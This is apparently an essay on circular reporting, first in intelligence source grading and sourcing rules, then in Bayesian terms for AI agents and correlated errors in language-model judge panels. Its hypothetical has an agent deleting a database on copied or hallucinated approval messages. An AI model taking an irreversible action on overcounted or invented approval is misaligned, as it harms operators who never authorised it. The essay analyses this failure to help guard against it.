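Samet's own study is the most detailed of the early ones. His subjects were US Army captains near the end of a career course for intelligence officers, who filled in a series of forms and repeated most of them two weeks later. He used the answers of 37 captains, 21 of whom had worked with the code before. He asked them to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one of the two grades from a report, and to estimate the missing one. Ten answered as if the two grades were unrelated. The other 27 expected an A source to have a 1, a B source to have a 2, and so on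 down the scale. When he asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

Samet thought this reasonable. If an officer knows nothing about a report except who supplied it, the best estimate of its truth is how often that source has been right. Reliable sources produce more true reports, so even careful graders would write B2 more often than B5. On this view the Army's rule is wrong because it requires officers to treat a source's reliability and a report's accuracy as unrelated.

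This defence justifies a correlation between the grades, but not copying one from the other. If an officer writes 2 only because the source is a B, a reader who takes the 2 as additional evidence counts the source's record twice, which is a small case of circular reporting within a single report. The figures from the field exercise fit either explanation. Kelly and colleagues report that Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) found signs of copying, since graders seemed to use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility, but not the other way round.

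### How differently readers interpret the same grade

Samet also asked the captains to imagine a report that their camp would be attacked the next day and to estimate the probability that it was true, given only a source grade or only an information grade.

| Source grade | Average estimate | Information grade | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 1 | 93% |
| B | 73% | 2 | 79% |
| C | 57% | 3 | 61% |
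| D | 36% | 4 | 38% |
| E | 18% | 5 | 21% |

The captains disagreed widely, even though the averages look orderly. Their estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. Given the same grade on the same report, one officer might read it as 40%, or odds of 3 to 2 against the attack, and leave the camp as it was, while another might read it as 80%, or 4 to 1 in favour, and evacuate. Even for "confirmed by other sources", estimates ranged from 70% to 100%.

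The captains agreed much more on how to rank reports than on how likely each was to be true. Samet had them estimate probabilities for all 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5, then compared the rankings that each pair of captains' estimates produced. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They also gave the information grade more weight than the source grade. Lowering the source by two levels had about the same effect on their estimates as lowering the information by one. Their estimates averaged about 75% for an E1 report and 38% for an A5 report. When they had to choose between a report with the better source grade and one with the better information grade, they chose the latter 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. This makes sense if the information grade already reflects everything the officer knows. But it also makes a mistaken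 1 very misleading, because a poor source grade beside it will do little to lower the reader's estimate.

These results may overstate how well the code works. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 captains who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent. The remaining captains gave similar answers when they repeated a form, but their answers were less consistent across different forms. According to Kelly and colleagues' account of Samet's work, about a third of the choices between two reports did not clearly match the probabilities the same person gave.

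More than 80% of the captains blamed any problems on intelligence officers being unable to assess and interpret the grades correctly, not on the code. Even so, 21 of the 37 favoured replacing the two grades with one.

### Reports with conflicting grades

An A1 or an E5 is easy to interpret because both grades are good or both are bad. With an A5 or an E1, the reader has to decide how to combine a good grade with a bad one. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) tested whether this makes people less consistent. In two small experiments with 57 participants in total, they asked analysts how likely information was to be accurate given various combinations of grades, and later repeated some of the questions. The analysts' two answers differed more when the grades conflicted.

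Two years later, Kelly and colleagues, including three researchers from the first study, cast doubt on this result. The first study's scoring method tended to record smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale. People give extreme answers to A1 and E5, so matching grades would have seemed to be read more consistently even if they weren't. Kelly and colleagues used a method that counted disagreements somewhat more heavily near the ends.

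They ran one experiment with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and another with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person rated six combinations of grades from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and likelihood of use, giving most of these ratings twice. In both experiments, people were most consistent when the grades differed moderately, as in A3 or C1. The analysts were least consistent when the grades matched. Kelly and colleagues then applied the new method to the data from 2023 and found a similar pattern, with an average error of 0.20 for moderate differences, 0.23 for sharp conflicts and 0.30 for matching grades.

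This doesn't prove that conflicting grades are harmless, because the new method is biased in the opposite direction. A fairer comparison uses combinations that people rate near the middle of the scale, where neither method favours one combination over another. In the 2023 data, C3 had an average error of 0.16, against 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may therefore make readers somewhat less consistent, but the evidence is weak.

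The experiments showed more clearly how people weigh the two grades. The analysts rated E1 slightly above A5 for accuracy but A5 above E1 for trustworthiness, even though the trustworthiness question was about the information, not the source. Members of the public also rated A5 higher for trustworthiness but showed no clear preference on accuracy.

The analysts resembled the public in other respects too. Kelly and colleagues suggest that both groups rely on general habits of judgment, though only 62% of the analysts said they knew the scales, and an analyst is not necessarily an expert in the code. Nobody in either experiment saw an actual report. An analyst at work would have the text as well as the grades, and might give the grades less weight.

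### Proposals to repair the code

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel (2019), who study how analysts judge evidence, criticise the code's basic design because it relies on vague terms such as "usually" and "fairly", which don't specify how often a source has been right. Readers can therefore interpret the same terms very differently, as Samet's captains did.

Irwin and Mandel also object that the code has no scale for independence. The top information grade depends on independence, but an officer can't record that two sources are partly independent. For example, two officials in one ministry may have read the same memo about a factory, and one of them may also have visited the factory. Their reports support each other more than two copies of the memo would, but less than reports from two separate visits would.

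Their other main objection is that a source gets a single reliability grade covering all subjects. The harbour clerk earned his A by reporting on ships, and would keep it even if he repeated a rumour about a coup. SIS had this problem with the established source who relayed a new sub-source's weapons reports. Samet had already suggested keeping a separate reliability grade for each kind of information a regular source supplies.

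To address this, Irwin and Mandel drew up questions for analysts to ask routinely when evaluating information. In a later paper (2024), they suggested having many people grade the same report and combining the results. This should reduce the effect of the differences between readers that Samet found, because cautious and generous grades would partly offset each other. It would not correct an error that all the graders share. For example, if none of them knows that the customs guard got his story from the smuggler, the average of a hundred grades will still be too high.

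Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single number for the probability that the report is true. The service would still record each source's reliability, but would use it mainly to manage its sources. "70%" is clearer than "probably true", and it keeps its meaning in translation. But officers would have to learn to grade accurately, so that about 70 of every 100 reports they graded 70% turned out to be true. Services often don't find out whether a report was true, so many officers would get little feedback. A single number would also hide whether a doubtful report came from an unreliable source or conflicted with other evidence.

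Others would keep two dimensions but describe each combination in words. Kelly and colleagues report that Icard has proposed a grid in which the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content is true, indeterminate or false. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) presents a formal procedure for classifying messages into descriptive categories. Icard's grid would distinguish a planted falsehood from an honest mistake, which the Admiralty Code cannot do directly. But an officer who has just received a report seldom knows whether the source is honest or the content is true, so much of the incoming material might be classed as "indeterminate".

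There is a good case for keeping the code simple. Officers can apply a letter and a number quickly, and Samet's captains largely agreed about which grades were better. More elaborate guidance does not always help, as Baker and Mace found with their flow diagram, and Irwin and Mandel's questions could also fail to help. The British police moved towards fewer grades because officers under time pressure had trouble using a larger number.

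For circular reporting, a record of how the source got the information would matter more than finer grades. A B2 grade in the Admiralty Code doesn't show whether the source saw crates come ashore or heard about them from someone else. The police record this distinction on a five-letter scale that patrol officers can use.

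## Tracing reports back to their origin

Two matching reports corroborate each other only if their sources are independent. To check this, an analyst has to trace each report back towards its origin. But analysts can seldom question the people who supplied or relayed the information, and the services that can question them often want to keep their identities secret.

Suppose the service watching the port receives two reports that the artillery shells have left by lorry. One comes from its own station abroad, which describes its source as "a contact with access to port officials". The other comes from an allied service, which describes its source as "a businessman in the shipping trade". The analyst needs to know whether they come from two sources or one.

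### How an analyst compares two reports

She starts by identifying the originator of each report and any sub-source. The service that issued a report may not have collected the information, and its informant may be quoting somebody else. The station tells her that its contact is the harbour clerk, who heard about the lorries from a customs guard. Two reports often share a sub-source, because informants in the same town or ministry tend to know the same people. This step fails if a service disguises its source or a source hides that he is repeating someone else's story. The CIA discovered only later that its fourth source on Iraq's mobile factories had hidden this.

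The analyst then asks how each person came to know. The person may have seen the lorries, heard about them, read a document or worked it out from an empty pier. The analyst can also ask for details that are not in the report, such as where the person was standing and who else was there. A witness can usually supply some of them, while someone repeating a story has to guess or invent. But a good liar can invent convincingly, and an honest person may forget that he heard the story before he saw the empty pier. Most sources also know only the previous link in the chain, so the clerk can name the guard but may not know whether the guard saw the lorries himself.

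Next she compares dates, wording and mistakes. She needs to know when each source learned of the event as well as when each service issued its report. If the businessman told his story on Monday and the clerk first heard about the lorries on Tuesday, the businessman did not get it from the clerk, but both could still have got it from the guard. Dates can therefore rule out one route without ruling out a shared origin, and they don't help if the services give only the date of issue.

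An odd phrase or unusual order of details shared by two reports suggests that they drew on the same text. Translators and editors can remove such similarities, but they can also create them, because a service's house style makes unrelated reports sound alike.

Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of a common origin than shared facts. Both reports put twelve lorries on the coast road, which a landslide had closed all weekend. Two independent witnesses would naturally agree about the road the lorries took, but would be unlikely to name the same wrong one. Mistakes of this kind helped to connect the early reports about uranium from Niger with the forged papers. An editor who corrects the road without noting the change destroys this evidence. But independent witnesses can also be misled in the same way, for instance by false company signs on the lorries. And comparing texts cannot prove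 independence, because a copied report and an independent one may be identical.

The analyst can also query the issuing service. A narrow question works best, such as whether the businessman heard the story from someone in customs, because the allied service can answer it without naming anyone. The service may still refuse to help, as the BND did when the CIA asked to question Curveball. It may also not know the answer, or may defend a source on whom its reputation depends. Asking also carries a risk for the analyst's own service, because the question reveals to the ally that she has a source close to a customs official.

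The ally replies that the businessman heard the story from an official at the port, but will not name the official. The analyst records what she has found.

| | Station's report | Allied service's report |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Harbour clerk | Businessman |
| Sub-source | Customs guard | Unnamed port official |
| When the source heard | Tuesday | Monday or earlier |
| How the sub-source knew | Unknown | Unknown |
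| Mistake | Closed coast road | Closed coast road |

She concludes that the reports probably have one origin and counts them as one source. The mistake about the road also gives her reason to doubt that the guard saw the lorries leave. Her record describes the claim's lineage, meaning where it began and who relayed it. It saves the next analyst from repeating the work only if it stays with the claim. A summary that keeps "two reports indicate" and drops the table will hide the reports' probable common origin from readers. The CIA's *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), a review of its analysts' methods after the Iraq errors, warned that caveats lost in editing could mislead readers.

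Showing that reports share an origin is easier than showing that they don't. A single link between the clerk and the businessman establishes dependence, but to establish independence the analyst would have to rule out every possible link, including people she has never heard of. Often she can honestly write only that she found no link, which is weaker than a finding of independence. It is therefore sensible that NATO bars officers from awarding a 1 unless they are certain the source is different, although few traces can give that certainty.

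### What American analysts have to cite

The WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence errors on Iraq, argued that readers should be able to check an assessment against its sources. In the *Analysis* chapter of its 2005 report, it recommended citations in all finished intelligence, the assessments that analysts write for officials, and pointed out that law and science already required them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued a sourcing rule in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. The current rule, Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, gives analysts three main ways to describe their sources.

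| Device | What the analyst writes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | An endnote with the originator, the date and an identifier that lets a reader find the source | Required whenever the text cites a source directly or part of the analysis depends on one |
| Source descriptor | A short account of what affects the source's quality, such as access, motivation, possible bias or the age of the information | Required, in the text or the endnote |
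| Source summary statement | An assessment of all the sources together, including which matter most and which corroborate or contradict one another | Strongly encouraged |

Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form, not an earlier assessment or a magazine article when the underlying report is available. Had this rule applied in 2002, it would have directed the Iraq Estimate's drafters to the DIA's report on the Iraqi major instead of *Vanity Fair*, provided they realised that the unnamed defector was the same man.

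The most original document an analyst can get may still be a relay's report. If the information came from a foreign service, the citation can identify the originator by country. An analyst who cited sources this way for the uranium claim could have cited a foreign service for the early reports and a journalist for the papers, without knowing that both came from the same forgery.

Counting endnotes can mislead too. ODNI counts a person, a document, a quotation or even a tweet as a source, so an assessment that cites twenty of Curveball's reports will have twenty endnotes that lead to one man. The summary statement is the natural place to explain this, because it should identify sources that are "meaningfully corroborative", but it is the only one of the three devices that analysts may leave out.

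Analysts must take the descriptor of an intelligence source from the original report and explain any substantial change to it. This helps keep the source recognizable as his reports circulate, but it doesn't help if the collecting service described the same man differently in two reports.

Directive 206 also lets an agency issue an assessment without full sourcing in a crisis, as long as it reissues the assessment with the sources within 30 days. Officials may have acted on it by then. If an analyst relies on a telephone call or a changing web page, the agency must normally keep a record for at least a year. Once that record is discarded, an investigator may be unable to trace the information any further.

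Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for analysts' methods, and ODNI and the individual agencies review assessments against them. The first standard is that an assessment should properly describe the quality and credibility of its sources, using the descriptors from Directive 206. It also encourages analysts to summarize the sources' strengths and weaknesses.

Neither directive expressly requires analysts to establish that their sources are independent. Directive 203 allows them to base their confidence partly on the quantity of source material, and an analyst who mistakes repetition for corroboration will overestimate that quantity. A careful analyst would probably check for shared sources when writing the summary statement, but the wording leaves much to the analyst's judgment.

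ODNI has amended Directive 203 since 2015, most recently to require annual training in the standards. The Federation of American Scientists' public index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, dates Directive 206 to 22 January 2015 and lists a supplementary standard from December 2024 on citing public and commercial information. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported that the supplement also covers services that use AI. Both directives remain on the official list on ODNI's website, *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI has since archived the website, which carries a notice that its policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

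### How source protection gets in the way

Intelligence services have good reasons to hide their sources. In early 2003, CIA officers warned that Curveball's family in Iraq would be killed if he were exposed. A service may therefore describe the same informant as a businessman in March and as a relative of an official in June, so that a spy who steals both reports cannot easily combine the clues. An analyst who reads both reports may then mistake the informant for two sources.

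The CIA found this problem in its own work on Iraq. On 11 February 2004 Jami Miscik, who led the agency's analysts, told them about an internal review of the prewar intelligence. *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures* (Jehl, 2004) quotes her as saying the review had found "cases in which a single source has different source descriptions". The differing descriptions made analysts more likely to believe they had a corroborating source. The review had also found reports that identified the source as reliable when the information came from "a subsource about whom we know little".

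The Washington Post's version was stronger. It said the review found several occasions when analysts had mistakenly believed that multiple sources confirmed the data, according to the quotation in the UK Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD*. Miscik's words, as Jehl quoted them, show that the descriptions could mislead analysts, but not that they did. The Post may have relied on a part of the speech that Jehl did not quote. Because both newspapers were reporting the same speech, they do not corroborate each other on this point.

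Reports also left out who had introduced a source. Jehl found that it was standard practice not to mention that defectors had come through the Iraqi National Congress, which was campaigning for an invasion. The 2002 Estimate used claims from two such defectors, one about mobile laboratories and the other about a possible nuclear site. The claims covered different subjects, so neither confirmed the other, but an analyst who knew of the connection could have asked whether the group had prepared both defectors. The DIA concluded that the group had coached the one who described the laboratories.

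George Tenet, the CIA's director, gave his staff 30 days to find a lasting way to tell analysts more about sources. His order applied only to the CIA, not to the DIA, which had issued the reports from both Curveball and the Iraqi major. Four months later the CIA had not put a plan in place, according to OODA Loop's *Fixing an Internal Problem Takes Time at the C.I.A*, a summary of a news report. A team under the agency's executive director had only recently run a pilot programme, and the CIA had not adopted it broadly.

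Access did improve. In 2005 *Analysis* described analysts as gaining "unprecedented and critically important access to operations traffic", the messages in which officers discuss their sources. It did not specify how many analysts had this access or which details they could see. It warned that analysts themselves would now have to protect the sources, by telling officials enough to judge a report but not enough to identify anyone.

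Originator control can also hide a shared sub-source. Under this marking, an agency that receives a report needs the originating agency's permission before passing it on. Suppose one agency holds the clerk's report and another holds the businessman's, both under originator control. Analysts at each agency may see only one report and hear that the other agency has "similar information". They could discover the shared sub-source only by comparing the reports, which both agencies might refuse to allow.

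A service could instead give each informant a permanent code number and put it on all his reports. Analysts would then see that two reports came from the same person without learning his name. But a spy could use the number to collect everything the informant had reported, and perhaps work out who he was. The number also wouldn't reveal a shared sub-source unless the service numbered sub-sources too. It would be safer to have a few people with access to both files compare them and tell analysts only whether the reports share a source, though the analysts would then have to trust a check they cannot repeat.

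Secrecy does not explain every gap in sourcing. *Analysis* accepted that the CIA often had good reason to restrict its most sensitive reports, but pointed out that people who could read an assessment were usually cleared to read the reports behind it. Better links to the sources would have shown these readers little that they were not already allowed to see. Readers with lower clearances may not see the same sourcing, because Directive 206 lets agencies change or remove it in less classified copies and requires them to remove it from copies meant for the public.

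### Burn notices and recalls

When a service decides that a source has been lying, it can warn other agencies not to trust him by sending a burn notice, which American agencies also call a fabrication notice. It can also issue a recall, which withdraws a particular report. A service normally needs to do both, because reports may leave out a source's identity to protect him, and analysts who receive the burn notice then can't tell which reports were his. In the Iraqi major's case, the DIA issued only a burn notice, and analysts were soon using his story again.

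A recall also has to reach everyone who relied on the report. Suppose the service recalls the clerk's report about the lorries. One assessment cites the report, a second cites the first assessment, and a minister's briefing paraphrases the second without citation. A recall sent to everyone who received the clerk's report might not reach the people who wrote or read the briefing.

An assessment lists the reports it used, but a report is written too early to list the assessments that will use it. Somebody therefore has to build an index that connects each report to every product that used it, directly or through another product. In 2005 the American intelligence agencies had no electronic system for tracking the sources of their finished intelligence.

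*Analysis* proposed storing a copy of every assessment with its sources, and electronically flagging withdrawn reports and the products that cited them. The legal databases Lexis and Westlaw, it noted, had long offered similar tracking. Directive 206 later supplied much of what such a system needs, because it requires findable identifiers and has agencies keep fully sourced copies. It does not require an agency to reissue an assessment when a report behind it is recalled. Under Directive 203, analysts should explain in a new assessment how their judgment has changed, but someone who reads only the old one will miss the explanation.

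Even a complete index would miss influence that nobody cited. Curveball's reports of mobile factories made some analysts more willing to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons. The recall of his reports gave those analysts a reason to reconsider their work, but a search for citations to him might not find it. Flagging a judgment also doesn't establish whether it still holds. An analyst has to remove the false report and judge again from the remaining evidence.

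Delay makes these problems worse. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had reported that Curveball's information was "all false", but the agency did not formally recall it until May 2004. Managers wanted the investigators to finish and were trying to gain access to Curveball, and analysts said their managers also worried about how withdrawing the information would look to the agency's leaders. Some caution was reasonable, because wrongly denouncing an honest source damages his reputation and discards true information. But the CIA could have marked the reports as disputed while it investigated, and corrected the label later.

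Some corrections never reach the reader. In 2005 the CIA still delivered most of its analysts' assessments on paper, and an electronic flag cannot appear on a printed copy. Officials may also remember the claim long after forgetting where they read it.

After the Iraq errors, the DIA began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning or recall attached. This helps people who look up a report, but not those who have only a paraphrase of it.

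## How much weight repeated reports deserve

An analyst who has traced two reports to one origin knows not to count them twice, but she still has to decide how much to believe them. She can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An AI agent that has four messages about one approval can use the same rule, and how confident it should be that the approval is real depends heavily on whether it treats the messages as copies or as independent reports.

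### The database example in numbers

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.10 is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

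Suppose, using invented figures, that the deleting agent starts with a probability of 0.10 that the operator approved the deletion, and that a message like the one in the shared channel appears in 40% of jobs where the operator has approved and 10% of jobs where the operator has not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so reading the message raises the odds of approval from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. Counting jobs gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 jobs, the operator approved 100, and the message appears in 40 of those and in 90 of the other 900. The operator therefore approved 40 of the 130 jobs with a message.

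The deleting agent then finds the ticket. The planning agent opened it because of the message, and would have done so whether or not the operator had approved. Given the message, the ticket is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.31. The same is true of the second subagent's reply and the log entry.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of approval |
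|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One message | 4 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| Four copies of one message | 4 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| Two independent messages | 16 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| Four copies wrongly treated as independent | 256 | 256 to 9 | 0.97 |

An agent that makes the mistake in the last row will estimate its chance of being wrong at about 3%, when the actual chance is about 69%.

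A later message can still add evidence. If the planning agent opens tickets only after phoning the operator, a ticket is more likely when the operator has approved, so it raises the odds of approval. For each new message, the receiving agent has to estimate how much more likely that message is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the messages it already has.

An agent should also consider the places where an approval ought to appear but doesn't. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives an example in which each source reports a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, so a source's silence divides the odds that the claim is true by 8. If the claim starts with a probability of 0.20, that probability rises to about 0.39 when two of three sources report it and falls to about 0.001 when two of six do. An agent that only counted confirmations would treat the two cases alike.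 But silence counts as evidence only if the agent consulted the source.

### What processing can and cannot add

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a general reason why copies add nothing. (In a Sybil attack, one participant in a network creates many false identities.) If a set of reports comes solely from one piece of evidence, together they contain no more information about whether a claim is true than that evidence does, where information means the average reduction in uncertainty. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that summarising, translating or otherwise processing a message can lose information about the world but can't create any.

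The database example shows how a relay loses information. Suppose the deleting agent can't see the channel and has only the planning agent's handoff. The planning agent reports an approval whenever the message is in the channel, but it also hallucinates an approval in 5% of the jobs without a message. The handoff therefore contains an approval in 43% of the jobs that the operator approved and 14.5% of those the operator did not. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 3, and the probability that the operator approved the job falls from 0.31 to 0.25.

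Now suppose a second agent also reads the channel directly. Like the planning agent, it hallucinates an approval in 5% of the jobs without a message, and its errors are independent of the planning agent's. If both report an approval, the probability is 0.30. The second report adds evidence even though it shares an origin with the first, because two agents seldom hallucinate the same approval by chance. A hundred more such agents could bring the probability closer to 0.31 but never above it, because they can correct one another's reading errors but not an error in the message.

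Reports from one origin can also contain different information from it. One agent may pass on the wording of the channel message, while another reports who posted it and when. Bara therefore rejects the rule that reports with a shared origin always count as one report.

The theorem is harder to apply to language models, because a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct it using what it learned in training. Such a correction can add evidence about a general fact, such as a city's location, but it is unlikely to help confirm an operator's approval, because the training data can't contain a decision made after the model was trained.

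### Why the reports alone cannot reveal copying

These calculations require knowing which reports are copies. Bara proves that no rule using only the reports can always compensate for lacking this information.

Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, support a claim that was as likely to be true as false before the reports arrived.

If the second report is a copy, it always matches the first, so both support the claim in 70% of cases where it is true and in 30% of cases where it is false. When both do, the probability that the claim is true is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30), or 0.70.

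If the reports are independent, both support the claim in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases where it is true and in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases where it is false. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845.

The agent sees the same two reports in both situations, so a rule that uses nothing else must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is halfway between the correct answers, 0.70 and 0.845, which is wrong by about 0.072 in either situation. Choosing an answer at random does no better on average. Bara's proof holds even if the rule uses the reports' accuracy, which an agent may not know in practice.

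An agent that knows how common copying is can still make a sensible estimate. If half of all such pairs are copies, it should estimate 0.753, which is correct on average but too high for every pair of copies and too low for every independent pair. The agent can only find the right figure for a particular pair by using information from outside the reports, such as a record of their lineage.

### Reports that are partly independent

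Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Their errors may be correlated, with a correlation r of 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. Survey statisticians use a formula to convert correlated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones, and it applies to reports too:

effective number of reports = m/[1 + r(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of reports. Wu proposes using this formula to discount evidence from sources that share an origin. Four reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4/2.5, or 1.6 independent reports. In the database example, each message alone would multiply the odds of approval by 4. All four together would multiply them by 4 to the power of 1.6, or about 9, which would make the odds roughly even.

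| Correlation r | Effective number of four reports | Probability of approval | Most that any number of reports could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.97 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents that agree carry slightly less weight than two independent ones.

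Bara derives the formula from a model in which reports are numerical estimates. Suppose a document gives a company's revenue with some error, and several agents read it, each adding an error of its own. Averaging their readings reduces the reading errors but not the document's error. If the document's error has variance σ² (variance is the average squared error) and each reading error has variance ν², the average of m independent readings has variance:

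σ² + ν²/m

If both variances are 1, one reading has a variance of 2 and the average of four has a variance of 1.25. More readings can't bring the average's variance below 1. Half of each reading's variance comes from the document, so r is 0.5 and, by the formula, four readings are equivalent to 1.6 independent reports. The average of 1.6 independent reports would also have a variance of 2/1.6, or 1.25.

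The formula is exact only in this Gaussian model, in which the errors follow bell curves of the same width and every pair of reports has the same correlation. For approvals, the formula is an approximation because they are yes-or-no, but it can be a good one. For the two reports with an even chance of being copies, it gives 0.756, while the exact value is 0.753.

The discount formula does worse when the correlations are uneven. Suppose three of the deleting agent's messages are copies of one another, and the fourth comes from an employee who independently heard the operator approve. The average correlation across the six pairs is 0.5, so the formula gives 1.6 reports and a probability of 0.51. An agent that knew where each message came from could discard two of the copies and reach a probability of 0.64 from the two independent messages left. Wu does not present the formula as exact and had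 not yet fitted it to data.

### Why separate agents make the same mistakes

Agents can make the same mistakes even when they read the evidence separately. Agents that run on one base model, the trained language model beneath their individual instructions, share its parameters and training text. If an ambiguous phrase misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others. Four such agents could each open the shared channel and, without copying one another, conclude that "the old customer database" means the one with real records, when the writer meant a test copy. Similarly, if the second reader hallucinates approvals in exactly the same jobs as the planning agent, its report leaves the probability at 0.25.

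Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models. In a larger set of 349 models, those with the same base architecture also agreed more often.

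Other researchers have applied the effective-number formula to panels of language models that judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops.

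| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Model and prompt combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

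The three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors overlapped heavily. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. A majority vote of the three leading models alone was still right slightly more often, so more independent evidence does not guarantee a more accurate answer.

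In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested a method that counts all the agents on one base model as about one vote. On 10,000 general-knowledge questions, it was 70.7% accurate, compared with 67.4% for a simple majority vote. The method helped there because the largest group of agents ran on the weakest model. It reduced accuracy in pools where the largest group ran on the strongest model. Berti-Equille found no way to tell the two situations apart without some known answers. Twenty questions with known answers were enough to identify a single agent that beat every voting method on three of the four tests.

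All these correlations come from judging and question-answering tasks. A short, clear approval message may cause fewer misreadings and an ambiguous one more, so these figures cannot be assumed to apply to relayed approvals.

### Thirty-two readings of one document

Bara tested the theory in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Agents read memos about companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the agents had to calculate the total. The memo's figures also differed from the true revenue by a random amount. The companies were fictional, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

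Bara then combined the estimates and calculated a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. A method that treated every report as independent produced intervals that contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report per memo, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same memo. The extra reports made the intervals much narrower without making the estimates correspondingly more accurate. When the method allowed for the shared memo, the intervals contained the true value between 85% and 94% of the time.

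Bara tested whether the number of reports was itself the problem by keeping it at 16 and varying how many memos the reports came from. Treating the reports as independent gave 40% coverage when all 16 came from one memo. When each came from its own memo, it gave 92.7% coverage, the same as the method that tracked origins.

Knowing the origin did not fully solve the problem, because the agents also tended to misread the same memo in the same way. Bara estimated the correlation between their reading errors at 0.719. Including the error in the memo raises the total correlation to about 0.81. The 32 reports were therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.8 if the reading errors had been unrelated.

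Allowing for the correlated misreadings brought coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to try this correction after seeing the simpler method fail, so the result is less convincing than a planned test. However, Bara estimated the correlation from a separate set of memos. The experiments used one small model and one kind of document, so 0.719 is not a general constant for language models.

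Bara also tested whether similar wording reveals a shared origin. For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports came from either one memo or four. A program replaced each report's explanation with text from fixed templates, making the explanations look alike or different without changing the estimates. A second program then grouped reports with similar explanations, as a system might to remove duplicates.

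Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.425. Changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by only 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. At every setting of its similarity standard, from stricter to looser, the program split reports that shared a memo or merged reports from different memos (or did both) more than 84% of the time.

This test was deliberately artificial, and ordinary copies may be easier to spot. The program also compared only the explanations, while an intelligence analyst looks for shared mistakes, such as two reports that name the same closed road. But shared mistakes are probably weaker evidence of copying when agents run on the same base model, because they can misread a document in the same way without seeing each other's work.

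### Data incest and covariance intersection

Engineers who combine data from sensor networks have long dealt with circular reporting, which they call data incest. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues use the term in *Decentralized Data Fusion*.

Suppose ship A estimates the position of a drifting buoy with a typical error of 2 kilometres, or a variance of 4. It sends the estimate to ship B, which has no sighting of its own and sends the same estimate back. Independent estimates combine by adding the inverses of their variances, so if A treats B's message as independent, it calculates 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and gets a variance of 2. After ten such exchanges, A's calculated error will be about 60 metres, although nobody has looked at the buoy again.

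The usual remedy when engineers can't trace the information is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. For two estimates of a single number with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P satisfies:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

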